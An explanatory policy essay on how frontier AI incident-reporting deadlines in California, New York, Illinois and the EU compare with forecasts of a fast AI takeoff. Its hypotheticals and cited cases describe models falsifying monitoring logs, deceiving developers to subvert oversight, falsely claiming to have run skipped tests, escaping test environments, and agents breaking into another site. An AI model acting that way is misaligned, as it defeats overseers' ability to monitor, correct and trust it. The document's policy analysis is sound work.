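# Incident reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws and the speed of a fast AI takeoff

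## What the laws time, and what a fast takeoff is

Incident reporting deadlines set how long the developer of an advanced AI model has to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong with the model. California has had such a deadline since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted deadlines that take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own. The limits range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the jurisdiction and the severity of the incident.

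Fifteen days may be a long time to wait for an incident report in a fast takeoff, forecasters' term for a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months, weeks or less, though it is short if AI keeps improving at the pace of recent years. Whether a report filed by the deadline would arrive early enough to help depends on which events start the reporting period, which never do, and what an official could do after reading the report.

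### Why governments ask for reports

The developer of a model has information that nobody outside the company can see, such as test results, logs of what the model did, and versions that are never released. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned an expert report on how the state should deal with this technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. It recommended adverse event reporting, a system for collecting accounts of harm after a product is in use. It reasoned that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every bad outcome, so a government needs some way to learn about the ones that happen.

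Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. In the bill's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that developers' voluntary disclosures were too uneven to rely on, and that prompt incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if models developed dangerous new capabilities. New York's lawmakers later borrowed the sentence for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but kept only "monitor effectively". That may be just a drafting choice, but California's version commits the state, at least on paper, to acting on reports,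 while New York's does not.

Incident reports serve different purposes, and not all of them require speed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. It distinguishes safety learning, where an industry studies past failures to avoid new ones, from accountability, where a regulator penalizes whoever was at fault. Few systems manage both, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. A report can serve either purpose even if it arrives some weeks late. Intervening while a danger is still growing requires faster reports, and this is the use that matters most in a fast takeoff. The paper's framework expressly excludes emergencies, so its lessons from older industries are only a partial guide here.

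### The terms

The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The EU has a similar category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

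The trigger is the legal condition that must be met before there is any duty to report. In the state laws, it is a "critical safety incident", defined as a short list of events, most of which involve death, injury or very large damage. The EU's term is a "serious incident". An event that doesn't meet the relevant definition has no reporting deadline, however remarkable it is.

The reporting window is the time a law gives a developer to report an incident. Depending on the law, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or determines that it took place. The window therefore never includes detection lag, the time between the start of an incident and when the developer notices it.

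Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, such as to write code for its own researchers, often before or without public release. The early part of a takeoff would probably happen inside a company. The state laws cover incidents during internal use, and they also require large frontier developers to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In California, both the summaries and the incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the online portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

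A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a model broke out of its test environment and engineers stopped it before it damaged anything, Wei and Heim would count that as an incident. Under the state laws, it would usually not trigger a reporting deadline unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that indicated a greater risk of catastrophe.

### The deadlines in force or enacted

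New York's act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's closely but allow less time. The EU AI Act sets no number of days for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, gives specific deadlines for these models. The Commission's *Article 73* page lists binding deadlines, but those apply to high-risk AI systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device.

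| Rule | Ordinary window | Shorter windows | Status | Text from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, same condition | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours, same condition | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
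| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay" | None | In force | act legal |
| EU Code of Practice (same models) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Enacted | European Commission |

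### Five steps between an event and a response

A reporting window covers only part of the time that passes before a government does anything. The whole delay has five steps.

1. The developer notices. This can take a while, and the evidence may not wait. The drafters of the EU code warn that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be gone by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident. For that reason the European Commission's code commits its signatories to keeping records before anything goes wrong.
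2. The developer decides that the event is reportable. Engineers have the facts and lawyers have the definition, and the two may not fit neatly. Whether a model's behavior shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", to take one phrase from the state laws, is a matter on which honest people could differ for some time.
3. The developer files the report within the window.
4. An official reads the report and understands it. All three states oblige an agency to review what developers send, but none sets a date by which it must do so. Understanding may be the harder part. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, had exceptional staff but too few of them. Scanning the frontier of AI development, they added, was "nobody's job" there.
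5. Someone with power acts. This is often a different person from the one who read the report. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security. They have no duty to pass it on, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to stop using a model.

Of these, the state laws set a deadline only for filing. In New York and Illinois, however, the seventy-two hours can start when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so any time it then spends deciding whether to report counts against the deadline. The one deadline for government action is in Article 73 of the EU act, which requires the national authority that receives a report to take appropriate measures within seven days. That deadline is part of the rules for high-risk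 systems, and a report on a frontier model under the voluntary code does not trigger it.

In a hypothetical case, on March 1, 2027, a model that a Californian company uses internally starts to falsify the logs engineers use to monitor it. An engineer notices the mismatch on March 12. Safety staff and lawyers argue for a week and conclude on March 19 that this is a critical safety incident, though nobody is in immediate danger. The company treats March 19 as the day of discovery and files its report on April 3, the last day allowed. An official at Cal OES reads the report, questions the company and understands the incident by April 13. The matter then goes to the Governor's office, and on April 24 the company agrees to restrict the model.

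The statute governed only fifteen of the fifty-four days that have passed. With everything else unchanged, the restriction would have come on April 12 under a seventy-two-hour window and on April 10 under a twenty-four-hour window. Cutting the window from fifteen days to one removes about a quarter of the delay. The other durations, which no state legislature has limited, are guesses, and officials might act faster if a report were alarming enough.

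Arguably, the company discovered the incident on March 12, which would make the report due on March 27. Cal OES might find that hard to check. California law requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It doesn't require the date of discovery, from which the fifteen days run, although Cal OES could presumably ask for it.

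### Fast takeoff and a rule measured in days

AI researchers write code, run experiments, read the results and plan the next training run. If AI systems could do most of this work, each better system would help build an even better one. In a fast takeoff, this loop would carry AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in months, weeks or less. This may not require new chips, since in a software intelligence explosion the gains come from better algorithms and training methods on the hardware that developers already have. Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff would last, and some doubt that the loop would sustain itself at all, because experiments take computing power and the easy improvements may run out.

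European regulators have at least allowed for the possibility of a fast takeoff. The European Commission's code lists the ability to automate AI research and to self-improve as potential sources of systemic risk. It also describes some risks as able to "materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations".

The length of a takeoff matters to a reporting rule because legal deadlines count calendar days, while AI progress may speed up. The speed-up is the number of days of progress at the ordinary pace that developers make in one calendar day. Multiplying the reporting window by the speed-up gives the amount of progress that can happen before a report is due. At a speed-up of ten, fifteen days cover 150 days of ordinary progress, or about five months, and seventy-two hours cover a month. The fifty-four days in the invented case would cover nearly a year and a half, and the Governor's office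 would be restricting a model that its developer had probably long since replaced. The speed-up would also probably rise during the takeoff, so the same fifteen days would cover more progress in the last month than in the first.

Some of the five steps might get faster too. A developer that uses AI systems as monitors could notice falsified logs within minutes, and an official with a capable assistant could digest a technical report in an afternoon. Legal advice, meetings and signatures would still take human time, and nothing shortens the fifteen-day limit when progress accelerates. SB 53 does provide for an annual review, starting by January 1, 2027, in which the California Department of Technology is to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the reporting window is not among the items listed for review.

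## How long a fast takeoff would last

Forecasters have put the length of a takeoff at anything from days to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. Most people would now call a six-month takeoff fast, though it is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

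Bostrom had little data to work with. Newer estimates are based on measurements of how much research effort it has taken to improve AI software, and most give a duration of months or years. They still differ widely, and some of the forecasters behind them have moved their dates by years, both earlier and later, in under two years.

### The feedback loop

The recent estimates are all based on a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some of this research improves software, which lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already owns. Those researchers then improve the software again.

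The loop is harder to sustain because each further gain takes more research than the last, and because adding researchers doesn't add computing power for experiments.

Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on which side is stronger. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this exact. Let S be the level of AI software. The amount of AI research labor is proportional to S, and the growth rate of software is then proportional to

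S^(λα) ÷ S^β

The exponent λα measures how much extra labor helps, after allowing for researchers getting in each other's way (λ) and for the fixed supply of computing power (α). The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Forethought calls the ratio λα/β the returns to software research, or r. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the burst of progress fades.

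Progress can accelerate very gradually even when r is above 1. For example, if λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is 1.2, which is also Forethought's median estimate. When software doubles, the extra labor alone would make progress about 23% faster, but harder problems offset most of that gain, so the next doubling arrives only about 3% sooner. If β were 0.4 instead, r would be 0.75 and the next doubling would take about 7% longer.

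If r stayed above 1, software efficiency would grow to infinity in a finite time. Forethought avoids this by capping software efficiency and lowering r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at the cap.

### Forethought's simulation

The simulation starts when a company starts using AI that can fully automate AI research. Forethought defines this as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The results depend on three parameters.

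- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves at the start than it did in 2020–2024. Forethought puts it between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey in which five AI researchers estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole. Their answers ran from 2 to 20 times.
- **The returns to software research** are the r defined above. Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1 at the start.
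- **The distance to the ceiling** is how much more efficient software can get before it reaches fundamental limits. Forethought's range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It is the most uncertain of the three.

The simulation holds computing power constant, so all of its progress comes from better software. Forethought assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software, so "three years of progress" means six years' worth of software progress.

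Forethought ran the model many times, drawing parameter values at random from these ranges. The average speed-up is the amount of progress divided by the time it takes.

| Progress at the recent pace | Made within | Average speed-up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 3 | about 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 9 | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 10 | about 20% |
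| At least 10 years | 4 months | 30 | about 10% |

Three years is roughly what separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from OpenAI's o3.

In a middling case, software starts out improving 8 times as fast as before, so a doubling that used to take three months takes about eleven days. r starts at 1.2, λα is 0.3, and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away. The doublings shorten slightly, to about ten days by the seventh, and then lengthen as r drops below 1. After four months, software has doubled about eleven times, which is nearly three years of software progress at the old pace. Overall AI progress in those four months is almost a year and a half, an average speed-up of about four. After a year, overall progress totals about 2.8 years, just short of the table's first row.

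In this case nearly all the gain comes from the initial jump, and the loop mostly keeps that jump from fading. A ninefold or thirtyfold speed-up lasting several months requires a larger jump, a higher r, a more distant ceiling, or some combination.

The probabilities in the table apply only if AI research becomes fully automated, with time measured from that day. They assume that each doubling of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) keeps adding as much capability as it has recently. They also assume constant computing power, which is conservative because companies would probably keep adding chips.

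Forethought also makes an assumption with the opposite effect, that people never delay the work to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. A report to Cal OES might cause such delays, so the estimates describe a takeoff in which reporting laws have no effect on the pace.

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. The table's figure of 30 times is an average over four months, which is easier to reach than the same average over a year.

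### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The best-known fast-takeoff forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates the timeline from that point, assuming no increase in the computing power used for training.

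| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding work, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all of AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 |
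| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. For the step from superhuman coder to researcher, they gave a 15% chance that no further work would be needed, and otherwise a median of four years. Because AI would speed up the work 5-fold at the start of this step and 25-fold by the end, the four years would become about four months. The next two steps would take humans 19 and 95 years without AI, but the speedup would grow even faster. They estimated that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year in total.

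Even in this aggressive forecast, bottlenecks limit the multiplier for the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that writing code would become about 100 times faster but that research as a whole would become only five times faster, since people would have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

These multipliers compare AI-assisted research with what people could do alone on a fixed stock of chips. That baseline is slower than the progress of recent years, when the stock kept growing, so a multiplier is larger than the corresponding speed-up as defined in the previous table. If software accounts for half of recent progress, a multiplier of 250 probably means a speed-up of 125 at most.

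The estimates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The estimate of human working time for the last gap alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts slower takeoffs. The model measures takeoff from the automated coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. The next stage depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Unlike in Forethought's simulation, computing power grows during the takeoff.

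In AI 2027's median case, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with Lifland's parameter values, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Much of the change came from new estimates of how quickly AI systems acquire research taste, which the group based on how quickly those systems had moved through the human range on other measures.

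Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three, so the median is somewhat over three years. Lifland then raised these chances by judgment to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The adjusted median is between one and three years.

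The group has since revised its forecasts several times, and the direction of the changes depends on whether the forecast is about the takeoff's speed or its date. The expected takeoff can become slower while its expected date moves earlier.

- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time it takes to train a new model before its improvements can be used. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unmodeled bottlenecks would hold any takeoff to at least six months.
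- In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The November update is more about arrival dates than durations, but if both milestones fell in 2027, less than a year would separate them. Expert-level AI is a lower bar than the superintelligence in the earlier forecasts. The update also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's paper. In that model, superintelligence arrives in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the loop.

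### Reasons to doubt a fast takeoff

Limited computing power is the most serious obstacle. Forethought's equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and computing power, so more AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips, at a diminishing rate. If the two are harder to substitute, a company with 900 times the labor and the same chips could soon have nearly all its researchers waiting for experiments, and adding more would contribute almost nothing. Forethought acknowledges that the assumption is important.

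Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that they would work about 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power, which is some evidence for the optimistic view that they could economize a good deal. But they were imagining a situation that none of them had worked in, and going from a tenth of the chips per researcher to one nine-hundredth is a large extrapolation.

Some economists and forecasters expect the loop to end early. Forethought's paper cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than one order of magnitude of software improvement, or about a year's worth at the recent pace of progress. Forethought expects several orders of magnitude. They disagree largely about how much room for improvement is left, which nobody has a good way to measure.

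The parameter estimates are another weak point. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them describes whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete comes more easily than the last, and changing it alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a model with 8 parameters, in which AI research is 99% automated around 2032 and superintelligence does not arrive by mid-2031. Evidence since February 2026, when the note came out, has favored the faster forecasts.

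Finally, progress may be continuing on trend, with some noise and an occasional step up. Kokotajlo took this possibility seriously in December 2025. Benchmark scores had been rising faster since 2024, but companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, and they could not keep increasing it at the same rate. On this view, growth should have fallen back toward its long-run average at about that time, but it did not.

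### Whether progress is already speeding up

In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drove the change. They were a one-time improvement in method, so the acceleration alone is not much evidence about whether AI was speeding up research.

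Stronger evidence arrived in the autumn, and the published part relies mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a model that beat the previous leader by five points would represent about four months of progress, though a single release couldn't show how long a faster pace would last.

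The fullest evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work there, with interviews and access to internal data. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

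The figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The two indexes also measure somewhat different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps on its own, and that Epoch's contains more mathematics at the top end. Todd gives Anthropic's index more weight for this purpose because coding would start a feedback loop.

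METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November below 4%. This surprise accounts for much of their revision.

A speed-up of 1.7 is far below 9, but it implies a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

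1. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training. If the whole is advancing twice as fast and computing power is not, software must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Software progress in turn depends on both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, the effective labor must have grown by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
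3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labor needed to keep going at the new rate rises over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times.

The last step also shows why a speed-up might not compound. Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the former pace. The speed-up would shrink if the company's models stopped getting better at research. Cotra argues that it could grow very quickly if they keep improving, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

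Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models multiply their work by about 12, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports deserve some suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answering similar surveys had proved badly calibrated. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

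A more direct measure is how much of the research AI has taken over. Anthropic has published a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended this trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, without allowing for any further speed-up from automation before then.

Well-informed people who accept the acceleration still disagree about the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a longtime AI commentator, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small differences in an accelerating process can change the outcome a lot. According to the same post, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

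Much of the acceleration was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could be explained by one step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the internal models makes that explanation untenable. Even METR could publish only part of what it saw, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

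## California's SB 53: fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws that applied during 2026, when AI progress was speeding up inside companies whose work outsiders could hardly see. It gives California a limited way to learn what happens inside those companies, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. New York and Illinois use the same definition of these incidents, so the same limits apply there.

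### Four kinds of incident

The California Legislature defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does.)
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
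4. Deception by a frontier model that targets its own developer and meets several further conditions.

Weight theft and loss of control become reportable if they injure even one person, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. That is still a high bar for theft, because copying the weights doesn't itself injure anyone. Any injury would come later, from what the thieves did with the model, and until then the developer would not have to report the theft.

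Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the company notices on February 10, 2027. In August someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen weights and tell the company on October 20. Its report is due on November 4, almost nine months after it learned of the theft. Even then, its lawyers might argue that the injury resulted from the attack, not the theft.

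Besides the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A $2 billion attack in which a hacker closely directed an AI agent would probably fall outside the definition, because a human was overseeing the agent. Three separate attacks costing $400 million each would also fall outside it, because the damage must come from a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count as damage.

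"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" might conceivably mean any harm, however small, once such a risk begins to come true. LawAI, a legal research institute, appears to think the harm itself must reach the thresholds, which is probably the more natural reading.

Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer might have to report before any harm has occurred.

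### The conditions for deception

A model's deception is a critical safety incident only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques. A model that openly ignores an instruction, or gets out through a network connection that somebody left open, may not have deceived anyone.
2. It uses them against its developer. Fooling a customer or another company's security staff isn't enough.
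3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that claims to have run a test it skipped has lied to its developer, but perhaps only to look as if it had finished the job.
4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. Developers run such evaluations on purpose and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. Deception during a test of something else, such as coding ability, is not exempt.
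5. The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. The Legislature gave no baseline for measuring the increase, and the word "demonstrates" suggests that a suspicion isn't enough. If a model edits its logs to hide that it skipped a tedious check, engineers might disagree about whether this is a harmless shortcut or the skill an AI would need to escape human control. The developer decides whether the event qualifies. If it decides that the event doesn't, Cal OES may never learn that there was a question, unless someone else reports it.

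In the best-known case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

The fifteen days start only when the developer notices the deception, and the better a model is at fooling its monitors, the longer that takes.

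### The two windows

The fifteen-day report goes to Cal OES. The 24-hour warning of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury goes to an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A city police department or the FBI might qualify. The authority doesn't have to be Cal OES, and SB 53 doesn't require the recipient to pass the warning on.

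The 24 hours seem to run from when a company discovers the danger. If it finds an incident on a Monday and realizes only the following week that lives are at risk, it would have a day from that realization to report it.

The shorter window was added to the bill late, prompted by a comparison with New York. In July 2025 SB 53 had a single window of fifteen days for reports to the Attorney General, while New York's legislature had already passed a limit of 72 hours. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, staff asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond to an imminent threat. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to keep the fifteen days and add a shorter deadline for alerting law enforcement, which staff thought was better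 equipped to act quickly. Later amendments sent the ordinary reports to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General.

The committee gives no reason for the fifteen-day limit in its discussion of timing. The EU's ordinary reporting limit for high-risk systems is also fifteen days, which may be a coincidence.

The committee's version of the emergency rule required disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours". The enacted version kept only the 24-hour limit, so a developer that learns of a danger to life can lawfully wait a full day, even if it could disclose the danger sooner.

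A developer that has alerted the police probably must still report to Cal OES within fifteen days. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill that way in a second analysis in September 2025. The bill's text is less clear, since it makes the fifteen-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one without explaining how the two relate.

In both analyses, staff's example of an event that would call for the faster warning was a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted definition, this probably isn't a critical safety incident if no one has released the weapon, because no harm has resulted and the model hasn't deceived its developer. Most companies would presumably call the FBI anyway, and other laws may require it, but SB 53 appears not to.

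Except in cases of deception, the 24-hour rule applies only when an incident has already caused harm and more is about to follow.

### What "discovering" leaves open

The Legislature didn't define "discovering", although the fifteen-day deadline depends on it. The invented company with the falsified logs could count from March 12 or March 19, depending on whether "discovering" means learning the facts or recognizing their legal significance. The law also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. It might be that of the engineer who first sees the problem, the safety team, or whoever has the authority to file a report.

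Automated monitoring can also make it unclear when a company discovered an incident. Suppose that one AI system flags a suspicious action by another on March 1, but no person reads the alert until March 20. A regulator could argue that the company discovered the incident when its monitor flagged it. The company could reply that an unread alert among thousands is not a discovery. Either might be right under the law's wording, and the dispute could become common if AI systems do more of the work inside a company than people can follow.

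SB 53's reporting section doesn't require developers to look for incidents, and the deadline doesn't run from when a careful company would have noticed one. The law addresses monitoring indirectly, by requiring large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes their approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A company that promised to review its logs weekly and didn't could face a penalty. However, the company writes the framework itself, and the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

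In the summary at the start of their September analysis, the committee's staff described reports as due "within 15 days of the incident", but the bill counted the 15 days from discovery.

### What a report contains and who may read it

A report must contain four items. The one about internal use, which was not in the July 2025 draft, may be the most useful in a takeoff because Cal OES would learn from it that the problem arose inside the company. A developer could probably satisfy the list without naming the model or saying whether the incident is over, how the company has responded, or whether other developers might have the same problem.

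A developer that learns more after filing may submit an amended report, but it doesn't have to. If it reports on day 15 and learns on day 20 that the incident is much worse, it has no clear duty to correct its report unless it now sees an imminent risk to life. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect an honest report that turned out to be wrong.

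Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, but Cal OES can choose whether to review what they send.

The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For reports about internal use, Cal OES must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Other AI developers may be running models with the same weakness, but they aren't among the recipients to whom Cal OES and the Attorney General may forward a report.

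The public will learn about incidents mainly through a yearly summary. Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary. An incident that a developer reports in late January 2027 might first appear in January 2028. Anonymizing will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed account could easily identify one of them. Cal OES must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

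California does not appear to have published any count of the reports it received in 2026. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports due from agencies, lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, with no filing recorded. The number may well be zero, given how few events would qualify. A zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that developers misjudged or concealed what did, or that the year's serious events fell outside the law's definition.

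### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES can read a report, pass it on and include it in the yearly summary, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand documents, question staff, inspect a company's systems, impose a fine or order changes to a model. A company would probably answer its questions voluntarily, since refusing to talk to an emergency agency would look bad.

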